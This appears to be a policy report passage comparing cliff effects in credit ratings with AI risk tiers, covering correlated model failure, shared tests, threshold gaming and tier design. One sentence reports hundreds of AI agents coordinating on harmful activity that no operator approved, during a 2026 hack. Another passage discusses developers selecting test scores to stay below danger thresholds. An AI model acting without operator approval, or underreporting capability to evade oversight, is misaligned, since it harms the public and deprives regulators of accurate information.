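An agent that loses a permission level may leave one job unfinished. But when many systems depend on the same decision, test or model, they can all stop or go wrong together. Credit markets have had three kinds of correlated failure, and each has a counterpart in AI.

| What the systems share | Precedent in credit | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
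| A trigger | A government's downgrade pulls down companies whose ratings can't exceed its own | An order against one model stops every product built on it |
| A measurement | One wrong assumption inflates thousands of ratings | A flawed test puts many models in the wrong tier |
| A component | Many firms rely on guarantees from one insurer, AIG | Many employers screen applicants with one model |

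A shared component can fail without any tiers. Tiers add another way for it to fail, since a regulator can reclassify it.

### A government's downgrade and its companies

Rating agencies seldom rate a company higher than its home government, a practice known as the sovereign ceiling. According to CCSI's *Sovereign Risk Ceilings* (2026), the government's rating still effectively caps the ratings of borrowers in emerging and developing economies. When an agency downgrades a government, it is likely to downgrade companies at the ceiling too, even if their finances are sound.

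Almeida, Cunha and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings*, used this practice to separate the effect of a downgrade from that of a country's economic troubles. They matched 73 companies rated at or above their government's level with similar companies in the same country rated below it. The lower-rated companies had somewhat weaker credit, so a national crisis should have hurt them at least as much as the higher-rated ones. But in the year of the downgrade, the higher-rated companies cut investment by 8.9 percentage points, from 26.6% of capital to 17.7%, while the lower-rated companies cut it by only 2.6 points.

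Bond yields also rose more for companies at the ceiling than for their peers, by 0.34 percentage points within three months and 0.61 points within six, according to Gillum's 2017 summary of the study. The two groups did not diverge when a government had fiscal trouble but kept its rating, which strengthens the case that the downgrade itself did the harm. But the sample is small, and most of the downgrades came during or after financial crises, when companies had few other ways to raise money.

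One trigger can also set off others. Bennett and colleagues warn that a securitisation may lose its favorable label and the bank may then lose its capital relief because of the same deterioration. Some rules require a bank to move cash collateral elsewhere if its rating falls too low. Where a government's rating limits its banks' ratings, a downgrade of the government could drain cash from several banks during the same crisis.

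The AWS trust-score design also has a ceiling, because it gives a chain of agents the lowest tier of any agent in it. If fifty workflows pass through one scheduling agent, demoting that agent restricts all fifty at once, however well the other agents perform.

### One wrong assumption behind thousands of ratings

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain why securitised debt was so sensitive to errors in the rating agencies' models. Suppose a bank pools two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, and sells a senior claim that fails only if both bonds default. If the defaults are independent, the claim has a 1% chance of failing. If the bonds always default together, the chance is 10%, the same as for either bond alone. To rate a pool, agencies had to estimate how the defaults were related, which they didn't have to do when rating a single company.

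Repackaging magnified any mistake. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 CDOs of 100 bonds, where each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years (equivalent to a BB+ rating). The middle layer of each CDO earned a BBB- rating. When they pooled the 40 middle layers and divided that pool into layers again, the new middle layer qualified for AAA.

If the true chance of default was 7.5% instead of 5%, the original bonds should have been rated two notches lower, but the repackaged AAA security should have been rated nine notches lower, at BBB-. At 10%, the repackaged security lost half its expected value and dropped off the rating scale.

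Banks had built many securities this way from subprime mortgages. Loans in the same pool often came from the same places and years, so borrowers were likely to default together. There was also little history from which to estimate the risk. Fitch used a model that assumed house prices would keep rising. In May 2008 Moody's acknowledged that a software bug had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities.

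By mid-2007 the US alone had 37,000 structured securities with the top rating. In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by other securitised debt, including 14% of those that had started at AAA. Of 30 AAA tranches in such CDOs that Merrill Lynch had underwritten that year, 27 fell to junk. By August 2008, an index of 20 mortgage securities originally rated BBB had an average rating of CCC and a price of about 5 cents on the dollar. Modelling errors help explain why so many ratings collapsed together, but they weren't the only cause. Griffin and Tang found that an agency had also rated securities more generously than its own model implied.

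Tests of AI models can also contain errors that affect many models at once. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 language models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got 160 of the questions wrong. On one question, every model chose the same "wrong" answer out of nine, and on six others 36 of the 37 did. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test, which would have led an evaluator who trusted the answer key to mark down every model.

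If several developers relied on the same capability test and it had this kind of flaw, they could all place their models in too low a tier. If the flaw were discovered, they would have to reassess all the models at once, much as the agencies had to reassess mortgage securities.

### One algorithm for two employers

A shared component can do harm even if it never breaks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, both firms may rationally choose the algorithm even though they would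 hire better people on average if both used their own recruiters.

In an invented example, one of three candidates is good. A recruiter ranks that person first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either is wrong, the good candidate is equally likely to come second or third. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
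|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm gives the firm a better chance whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each has a 42.5% chance, compared with 44% if both had kept their recruiters. The second firm to use the algorithm only gets the next name on the same list, whereas a second recruiter would look at the candidates afresh and might notice someone the first one missed.

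The loss in this example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that such losses are limited in a more general model, with any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Raghavan's co-author is Jon.) If each firm picks the source that serves it best, given what the others use, the people they hire are worth, on average, at least half as much as those they would hire if someone assigned the sources to get the best overall result. The guarantee requires every source to be more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. It applies to the average quality of decisions, so it doesn't cover what happens when a model suddenly becomes unavailable.

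### How often different models make the same mistake

Using several models protects against errors only if the models get different questions wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

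Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Businesses that each pick one of the best models may therefore get less variety than they would expect from the number of suppliers.

Kim and colleagues also used real CVs to simulate a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so shared errors explain only part of the difference.

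Models can also give the same wrong answer because a question is hard or has a tempting wrong option. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same leaderboards and allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models share makes the question look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed unrelated to one another. The similarity appeared only after they added other companies' models.

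The dispute matters less to someone who wants a second model as a backup, because the backup doesn't help if both models fail on the same question, whatever the reason. The cause does affect the remedy, since using more varied models could reduce shared habits but might not make a hard question easier.

Recent results suggest that voting among models often helps little. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

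Copies of the same model add even less information. If *n* forecasters have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of a model, so ten copies carry about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters.

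A similar result for models from different companies is less convincing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome was the same for all three models. If yes and no were equally common, two forecasters who picked random probabilities between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. The 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models reason in similar ways. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters and found none, though the test could easily have missed a small effect.

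Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well their answers to the same open-ended prompts compressed together, after allowing for length and the characters used. Answers with a similar structure compress better as a pair. Five-model groups chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, about 10% fewer than the 12.7 from equally capable groups.

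These experiments mostly concern wrong answers, but agents can also share a willingness to do harm. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In that hack, hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused.

### A thousand deployments

The average loss can be a poor guide to the danger. Suppose 1,000 deployments all use one AI model, and each year there is a 2% chance that a regulator suspends it. The expected loss is 20 deployments a year, but in any given year either all 1,000 stop or none do.

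Now suppose the deployments use ten models, 100 on each, and each model has an independent 2% chance of suspension in a given year. The expected loss is still 20 deployments. The chance of at least one suspension is now about 18%, but the chance of losing every deployment is about one in 10<sup>17</sup>.

Finally, suppose all ten models' tiers depend on the same test. Each year there is a 1% chance that someone finds a flaw in the test and the regulator suspends every model until its developer has repeated the assessment. Each model also has a separate risk of about 1%, so its total risk remains 2%. The last column of the table gives the average number of deployments left without a replacement, assuming other suppliers can replace up to 200 at short notice.

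| Arrangement | Chance of any suspension in a year | Chance that all 1,000 stop | Average number stranded per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 2% | 2% | 16 |
| Ten independent models | 18% | Almost zero | 0.1 |
| Ten models, one shared test | 11% | 1% | 8 |

The shared test restores half of the danger that using ten models had removed. If a flaw in the test were the only reason for a suspension, using ten models would give no protection. A customer who compared suppliers by name would not notice this dependence, because it comes from how the regulator classifies the models.

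Variety also has a political drawback. With ten independent models, failures that cut off at least some users happen about nine times as often as with one model, and a regulator or a company's board may find frequent small failures harder to defend than a rare large one.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

One reclassification has already cut off all users of leading AI models at once. At 5:21pm on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employs. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that it had to disable both models for every customer in order to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department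 had sent the order.

Americans also lost access to the models, even though the order did not bar them, presumably because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality quickly enough. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check nationality. With such controls, a similar order might affect only the users it names.

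The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing its security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026) reports that access began to return the next day. Users went without the two models for almost three weeks.

The loss was probably milder than the length of the suspension suggests. Anthropic's other models remained available, and the company had launched the two suspended models only days earlier, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was open to all users and Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Few customers can have come to depend on either model so quickly, and most could go back to whatever they had used the week before. A suspension a year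 after launch, with thousands of products built on the model, would be much harder for customers to cope with.

It is unconfirmed where users went or whether their arrival strained other providers, and Anthropic's statement covers neither point. Data on daily usage, response times and outages at Anthropic's competitors in the second half of June, and on use of Anthropic's older models, would help answer both questions.

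The case also shows how one standard could affect the whole industry. Anthropic understood that the government was acting in response to a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It described the jailbreak as narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without one. It argued that every provider's safeguards have similar weaknesses, so applying the same standard to all of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, and the government's letter gave no details to check it against. But if Anthropic is right about the safeguards, a regulator that applied that standard consistently would have to suspend every leading model at once, and users would have no comparable model to switch to.

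## Does the evidence from credit ratings carry over to AI?

The evidence on gaming carries over to AI better than the evidence on forced sales. Gaming and forced sales both depend on particular conditions, and AI tiers meet only some of them. Research on rules for cars, banks and ambulance services fills some of the gaps, because those rules, like most AI rules, classify things that the people responsible for them can change.

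### Conditions for a forced sale

A downgrade to junk leads to forced selling when its consequence is automatic, many owners are under the same rule, and few other investors are free to buy.

In AI law, crossing a threshold usually has automatic consequences for the developer but not for its customers. When a model passes the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, its provider takes on new duties, but businesses can keep using the model. An order to withdraw a model is more like a forced sale, because every user has to stop at once. However, the order isn't automatic, since officials decide whether to issue it, and the damage depends on what users can switch to. When a US order led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026, most customers could go back to an older one.

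Company frameworks leave more to the judgement of executives, who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and often what to do about it. Insurers' capital rules refer to the agencies' ratings, whereas a developer's risk levels mainly govern what the developer itself does.

Agent permissions can have the most automatic consequences, since software may demote an agent in the middle of a job. But companies usually set their own limits, so a demotion at one company doesn't restrict agents at another, and an employee can often finish the work. A vendor could cause wider disruption by changing a setting for all its customers.

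### Conditions for inflated ratings

Inflation requires a threshold worth crossing, a measure someone can manipulate and an assessor with a reason to be lenient. AI tiers meet these conditions more fully than credit ratings do.

Developers can easily improve their published scores by selecting which results to report. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, chance alone would have made the best score about two standard deviations too high. A developer trying to stay below a danger threshold could select low scores instead.

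*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that AI developers also choose and pay for outside evaluations, and compares this with credit ratings before 2008. The comparison is imperfect because developers usually set the final risk level themselves and because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, philanthropic funders pay for part of the evaluators' work.

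| Condition | Legal categories | Company frameworks | Agent permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic consequence | Yes for duties, no for withdrawal | Partly | Yes, if software enforces the level |
| Many users under one rule | Yes, if officials withdraw a popular model | Only the developer's customers | Rarely |
| Few substitutes | Only if an order covers most leading models | Depends on competitors | Rarely, while people can do the work |
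| Valuable line | Yes, especially for small companies | Yes, if safeguards delay a release | Yes, for users and vendors |
| Measure open to manipulation | Yes for a product's purpose, less so for compute | Yes | Yes |
| Conflicted assessor | Yes, providers usually classify themselves | Yes | Often |

### Outcomes, prices and direction

Defaults are common enough to test a rating scale. At the long-run rates, an agency that follows 1,000 companies in each grade for ten years can expect about 14 defaults at BBB and 56 at BB. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. If 50 powerful models each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would still be a 37% chance that none of them caused one in two years. The absence of catastrophes therefore doesn't show that a developer put its models in the right tier. But agents' everyday mistakes, such as wrong refunds,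 happen often enough for companies to test permission levels against outcomes.

Bond investors can also check ratings against market prices. The price of insurance against default helped predict which of the insurers' bonds would fall to a lower capital class. Prices can be wrong, but informed traders can at least in theory detect the error, as *Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory* (2026) points out. No market price tracks how dangerous an AI model is. A developer's share price is a poor substitute, because a more capable model may be both more dangerous and more profitable. Premiums for AI insurance might eventually help, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk.

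The harm also spreads differently. When insurers sell a bond, its price falls for every other holder. Withdrawing an AI model doesn't make rival models less useful. It could make them slower or more expensive if displaced users compete for a limited number of chips, but that is a shortage of capacity, not a fall in the value of something people already own.

Finally, companies fall below investment grade when they have become weaker, while AI models usually cross a threshold because developers have made them more capable. Developers can often anticipate this, so crossing the threshold is less of a shock than a downgrade, but they also have more time to find a way around it.

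### Abilities that appear suddenly

A cliff is easier to defend if the risk itself jumps. Researchers have reported "emergent abilities" that are absent in smaller language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the main objection, raised by Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, that the jumps may come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the task rises from 11% to 60%. A pass-or-fail test of the whole task would show a jump even if accuracy on each step had improved steadily. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that the jump disappeared for some abilities when researchers used more continuous measures.

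That objection matters less to a regulator than to a scientist. If a weapon works only when someone completes all ten steps correctly, the danger depends on the success rate for the whole task, so a steady improvement in skill could cause a steep rise in risk.

Newer evidence suggests that some abilities do appear abruptly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small language models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it assigned to the correct answer stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved version and the next. Probability is continuous, so pass-or-fail scoring can't explain the jump. The researchers traced it to the model learning which earlier parts of the text to use.

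The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, and the tasks were far simpler than anything in a safety framework. If dangerous abilities develop in the same way, a sudden increase in duties would make sense when a model acquires one. But a compute threshold would be a poor way to find that moment, because models of the same size learned the task at different points in training, and some of the smallest never learned it.

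### Cars that gained weight

Car makers have much finer control over their products than most companies have over their credit ratings. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) studied two US policies with sharp steps, the Gas Guzzler Tax and mandatory fuel-economy labels. They found that car makers adjusted fuel-economy ratings precisely, so that cars just qualified for better treatment.

Japan's fuel-economy rules had a more harmful side effect. They set easier targets for heavier cars, with the target dropping in steps as weight increased. A manufacturer whose car was slightly too light for an easier target could make it heavier instead of more efficient. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that cars' weights bunched at these steps. In a 2014 draft, they estimated that manufacturers had responded to the policy by making 10% of Japanese vehicles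 heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people in a crash. The researchers put the cost of the extra weight at roughly $1 billion a year.

In most of the credit evidence, gaming hides the risk without changing it. The Japanese case shows that gaming can also make the product worse. This is most likely when a rule gives easier treatment based on something other than the harm itself. For example, the density test in the 2023 US chip rule gave manufacturers a reason to make a chip larger without making it any less useful for training AI.

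Even so, the weight steps made the cost of compliance more equal by setting easier targets for heavy cars, since a large car needs bigger changes than a small one to meet the same target. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based rule was more efficient than a single target for all cars, despite the gaming. A single target was more efficient still if manufacturers could trade credits earned by exceeding it.

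### Banks that put off growing

Banks, like AI developers but unlike downgraded companies, take on new duties as they grow. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set a threshold of $10 billion in assets, above which banks became subject to examinations by a consumer-protection agency, a cap on debit-card fees and annual stress tests.

Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), by two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares roughly five years before the Dodd–Frank Act with five years after it. Among quarterly records of banks with assets between $9 billion and $11 billion, the share below $10 billion rose from 48% to 77%. The study found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion. Before the Act, about 15% of the records just below $10 billion belonged to banks that spent the next four quarters above it, compared with about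 7% afterwards. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) also found that banks just below the Act's thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly.

Even fairly inexpensive duties had this effect. Alvero, Ando and Xiao, in *Watch What They Do*, used the bunching to estimate what the duties cost. Crossing $10 billion cost a bank about as much as a 0.41% tax on its annual profits, and crossing $50 billion added the equivalent of 0.11%. Duties for AI developers could therefore affect decisions near a threshold even if they cost little compared with the developers' profits.

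A stronger test became possible from 2020, when regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold for large banks with thresholds at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. According to the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), bunching below $50 billion then declined, and banks grew past that size about twice as often. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, more weakly, below $250 billion. Few banks are this large, so the figures are rough, and several crossed the new thresholds anyway. If the EU raised its compute threshold, researchers with access to developers' records could run the same test by checking whether any cluster of models below the threshold moved up with it.

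A bank that stays small isn't necessarily gaming the thresholds. The New York researchers point out that a very large bank can endanger the whole financial system, so discouraging growth may be useful at higher thresholds.

But avoidance can also hurt people outside the company. Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022), in *Strategically Staying Small*, studied a $250 million threshold in a 1995 reform of the rules on lending to local communities. Banks bunched below the threshold, and those near it rejected more loans in low- and moderate-income areas, the places the rules were meant to help. Other banks did not make up for the lost lending. Research on forced bond sales mostly measures losses to investors and issuers, so it can miss this kind of harm. An AI developer might similarly withhold a useful feature because it would put the product in a stricter category.

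### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

English ambulance services are the closest parallel to developers that assess their own models, because the services reported their own performance. Their target was to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies (Category A calls) within eight minutes. From 2002 the government gave each service a public rating of zero to three stars, based partly on this target. Managers of services with no stars risked losing their jobs.

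*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Response times normally tail off gradually, but some services recorded a spike at eight minutes. The definition of an emergency left even more room for manipulation. The share of emergency calls that services put in Category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Nobody systematically audited the figures.

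Yet much of the improvement was real. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that 3 of 32 services met the target in 2000–2001 and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–2005. Wales had the same target but no star ratings, and its service reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time. According to an official estimate, even the most dramatic alterations to response times could have improved a service's reported performance by at most 6%, compared with total gains of up to 20%. That estimate doesn't include gains from reclassifying calls. A later audit found that 6 of 31 services had misrecorded their times, and that some had changed a call's urgency after finishing the job.

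The ambulance services recorded each call, so investigators could look for suspicious patterns around eight minutes. Ratings research can seldom separate real improvement from gaming this clearly, because nobody observes a company's true chance of default. The ambulance evidence also suggests that finding some gaming in an AI regime wouldn't prove that the regime had failed.

### How much carries over

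Credit ratings provide weak to moderate evidence about sudden jumps in AI rules and permissions. AI laws deliberately make duties jump at thresholds, but few of these jumps force customers to act at the same time, as a downgrade forces bondholders to. The comparison is strongest for orders to withdraw a widely used model. Agent permissions can also change suddenly, though usually only within one company.

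The evidence from credit ratings is a strong guide to whether AI developers will have an incentive to game thresholds, and a moderate guide to how much they will do it. Companies have adjusted cars, bank assets, response times and AI chips to fit thresholds, so the behavior isn't limited to finance. It is most likely where a developer classifies its own product using a description or test it can choose. Evidence that developers have done this with AI models is still limited, and the credit data can't show how common it will become.

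The evidence on **correlated failure** carries over to AI moderately well. A shared model or a flawed test can affect many AI systems at once, much as one wrong assumption affected thousands of mortgage securities. But AI has no equivalent of the falling prices that spread losses to other bondholders, and users can often switch models. The risk would be much higher if a single order or discredited test also made most of the alternatives unavailable.

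## How can tiers be designed so that less hangs on the line?

If the consequences of a rule grow gradually with the risk, no single point on the scale matters much and the cliff effect disappears. Legal scholars disagree about how often lawmakers can write such a rule. Where lawmakers can't, they can still make a threshold harder to game and less damaging to cross.

### Smooth laws and sharp lines

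Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, calls a law smooth if a gradual change in someone's conduct leads to a gradual change in the legal result. In a bumpy law, the same change sometimes makes no difference and sometimes a dramatic one. In one of Kolber's examples, US jurors may have to decide whether a driver who killed a pedestrian showed ordinary recklessness, which is manslaughter, or extreme recklessness, which is murder. Courts don't usually tell them what sentence each verdict carries, so they have little basis for placing the line. A slightly misplaced line can add decades in prison, whereas it would change the sentence only slightly if punishment rose gradually with recklessness. The argument applies well to AI because nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

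In *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, Fox and Goldin (2020) compare sharp cutoffs with sliding scales on efficiency, complexity, administration and tax planning. They conclude that sliding scales are frequently feasible and often serve the aims of tax policy better. *Buenas Notches* describes an $8,000 US tax credit for first-time home buyers that in 2009 excluded single people with incomes above $75,000. When lawmakers extended the credit in 2010, they replaced the cutoff with a gradual reduction.

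Romano (2023) objects in *Cognitive Bias as a Factor in Determining the Efficiency of Sliding Scales* that sliding scales are usually more complex, so people make systematic mistakes and the gains from using them may be smaller than predicted. Many taxpayers in Pakistan misjudged even a sharp cutoff. The objection probably matters less for a large AI developer with a legal department than for a small company with its first high-risk product.

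Katz and Sandroni (2021) argue in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality* that sliding scales have a deeper problem, because they require someone to rank the in-between cases and often nobody can. In an example they take from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, six people shouting outside a government building and a thousand people scattered across Hyde Park may both be borderline crowds. Adding a seventh person makes the small group more of a crowd than it was, but not more of a crowd than the thousand. Numbers and density both matter, and there is no formula for weighing one against the other.

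AI risks are often hard to compare. A chatbot that gives mediocre medical advice to ten million people and an agent that controls the floodgates of one dam are both worrying, but a lawmaker who wanted to set duties in proportion to risk would have no agreed way to rank them. This is a strong objection to a sliding scale for the EU's high-risk uses, but a weak one to a scale based on training compute, revenue or refund size, which can be measured in units.

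Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, defend thresholds as imperfect but necessary. The Institute for Law & AI published their comments, but the views are their own. They point out that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is no less arbitrary than one of 66, and governments manage anyway. They worry more about thresholds that nobody updates, which end up covering harmless models, missing dangerous ones, or both. The final draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, allowed for inflation but had no other way to update its scope. Arnold and Bernardo recommend regular reviews by a body with enough expertise, and a clause stating the law's purpose so that officials can't extend it to everyday chatbots.

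### A sliding charge in the invented example

In the invented example at the start of this report, a score of 50 or more triggered duties costing €400,000. Suppose the law instead imposed duties costing €8,000 for each point above 49, reaching €400,000 at a score of 99. Each point is still worth €10,000 to the developer, so each extra point would leave it €2,000 better off.

| Score | Kept under the hard line | Cost of sliding duties | Kept under the sliding scale |
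|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | €490,000 | none | €490,000 |
| 50 | €100,000 | €8,000 | €492,000 |
| 70 | €300,000 | €168,000 | €532,000 |
| 89 | €490,000 | €320,000 | €570,000 |
| 95 | €550,000 | €368,000 | €582,000 |
| 99 | €590,000 | €400,000 | €590,000 |

Nobody now gains by stopping at 49. All 51 developers who would have chosen scores from 50 to 100 without the law keep those scores and take on some duties. Only 12 took on duties under the hard line. Total spending on duties rises from €4.8 million to €10.6 million.

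However, ten of the 12 developers who would have crossed the hard line now have lighter duties. If a product that scores 90 needs the full €400,000 of audits to be acceptably safe, the sliding scale requires too few. The 39 developers who would have moved down to a score of 49 also no longer do so. If they would have done it by removing risky features, the public loses that benefit.

The slope also can't be too steep. At €12,000 a point, each extra point would cost the developer €2,000 more than it earned, so all 51 developers would stop at 49, more than under the hard line. Lawmakers seldom know what a point is worth to a company, so they could easily set the slope too steep.

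A developer could also still save €368,000 by relabelling a product that scores 95 as a 49. But lowering a score from 50 to 49 saves only €8,000 instead of €400,000, and an unintentional test error of three points changes the bill by at most €24,000.

### More and smaller steps

A regulator that can't use a formula can divide the scale more finely. In 2021, US regulators replaced the six capital classes for life insurers' bonds with twenty. Levy, Gupta and colleagues (2021) calculated the new charges in *Revisions to the RBC C1 Bond Factors*. They did the work at Moody's Analytics, a sister company of the rating agency, for the life insurers' trade association and the regulators' association. Kelkar, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Life RBC C-1 factors*, list the charges that took effect. The old charges had risen slightly since the period Koo studied.

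| Rating | Charge before 2021 | Charge from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.39% | 0.16% |
| A- | 0.39% | 1.02% |
| BBB+ | 1.26% | 1.26% |
| BBB | 1.26% | 1.52% |
| BBB- | 1.26% | 2.17% |
| BB+ | 4.46% | 3.15% |
| BB | 4.46% | 4.54% |
| BB- | 4.46% | 6.02% |

On $10 million of bonds, a downgrade from BBB- to BB+ used to add $320,000 to an insurer's capital charge and now adds about $98,000. The charge now rises by 45% at that step, almost the same as at the steps on either side, so the investment-grade line no longer stands out. Kelkar and colleagues expected the reform to raise capital charges for insurers' bonds by 5% to 20% on average, so it did not make the rules more lenient overall.

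The new scale also removed the advantage of buying A- bonds at the AAA charge. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Weinlich, which found that insurers then took less risk in pursuit of yield on public bonds. But the paper also found that they turned to bonds with private ratings, which rating agencies do not publish. The share of life insurers' bonds with such ratings rose from about 5% at the end of 2020 to 10.4% at the end of 2024. The insurers whose charges the reform raised most shifted most toward these bonds, especially if they had little spare capital. There was no sign of this difference before the reform.

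Private ratings appear to be inflated. When Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds from the same company in the same quarter, the privately rated ones had capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower. Among bonds with the same rating, those with private ratings paid almost a percentage point more in interest, which suggests that investors saw more risk in them. The reform had appeared to make the most affected insurers' portfolios safer, but about half of that improvement disappeared after a correction for inflated ratings.

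The reform therefore did some good, but finer steps gave insurers more reason to seek a favorable rating. The EU could similarly spread its duties for large AI models over several compute levels, requiring documentation at the lowest level, safety tests higher up and outside audits at the top. Compute can be measured precisely enough for this, but capability tests may be too imprecise. If a test's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, a model whose true score is in the middle of a tier two points wide has only a 26% chance of being placed in it. Such mistakes do little harm if neighboring tiers have similar duties, but developers and regulators would have many more results to argue about.

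### Separate lines for moving up and down

A company can make an agent flip between permission levels less often by setting the score for promotion above the score for demotion, as AWS does. The gap has to be wide compared with the noise in the score. The agent described earlier, which is right 72% of the time, changed tier at about half of its reassessments because each one covered only 50 actions. Promoting it at 76% and demoting it at 70% or below would still change its tier at 37% of reassessments, but promoting it at 71% and demoting it at 60% or below would cut that to 8%.

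This stability also makes the company slower to react to a real decline. Suppose the agent's true accuracy drops to 65%, too low for its tier. The next reassessment has an 81% chance of demoting it with a single line at 71%, but only a 27% chance with the wider gap. Two agents with identical scores can also have different permissions because one was promoted earlier. Separate lines therefore suit measures where a slow response does little harm, such as the accuracy of address changes, but not signs that someone has hijacked the agent.

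### Grace periods

A grace period delays the consequences of crossing a threshold. An insurer with six months to deal with a downgraded bond could wait for more buyers. But the harm the rule is meant to prevent can continue in the meantime. And if many holders have the same deadline, they may all sell just before it, so their grace periods should start at different times or the requirement should rise in stages.

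A grace period could let a demoted AI agent finish the job in progress. The software would block it from starting new work but let it finish canceling and replacing a customer's contract while an employee watched. Regulators withdrawing a model could first bar new customers and give existing ones a few weeks to switch. They would need the power to skip this delay when the danger was immediate, but the more often they used that power, the less customers could rely on having time to switch.

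### Several measures and margins for error

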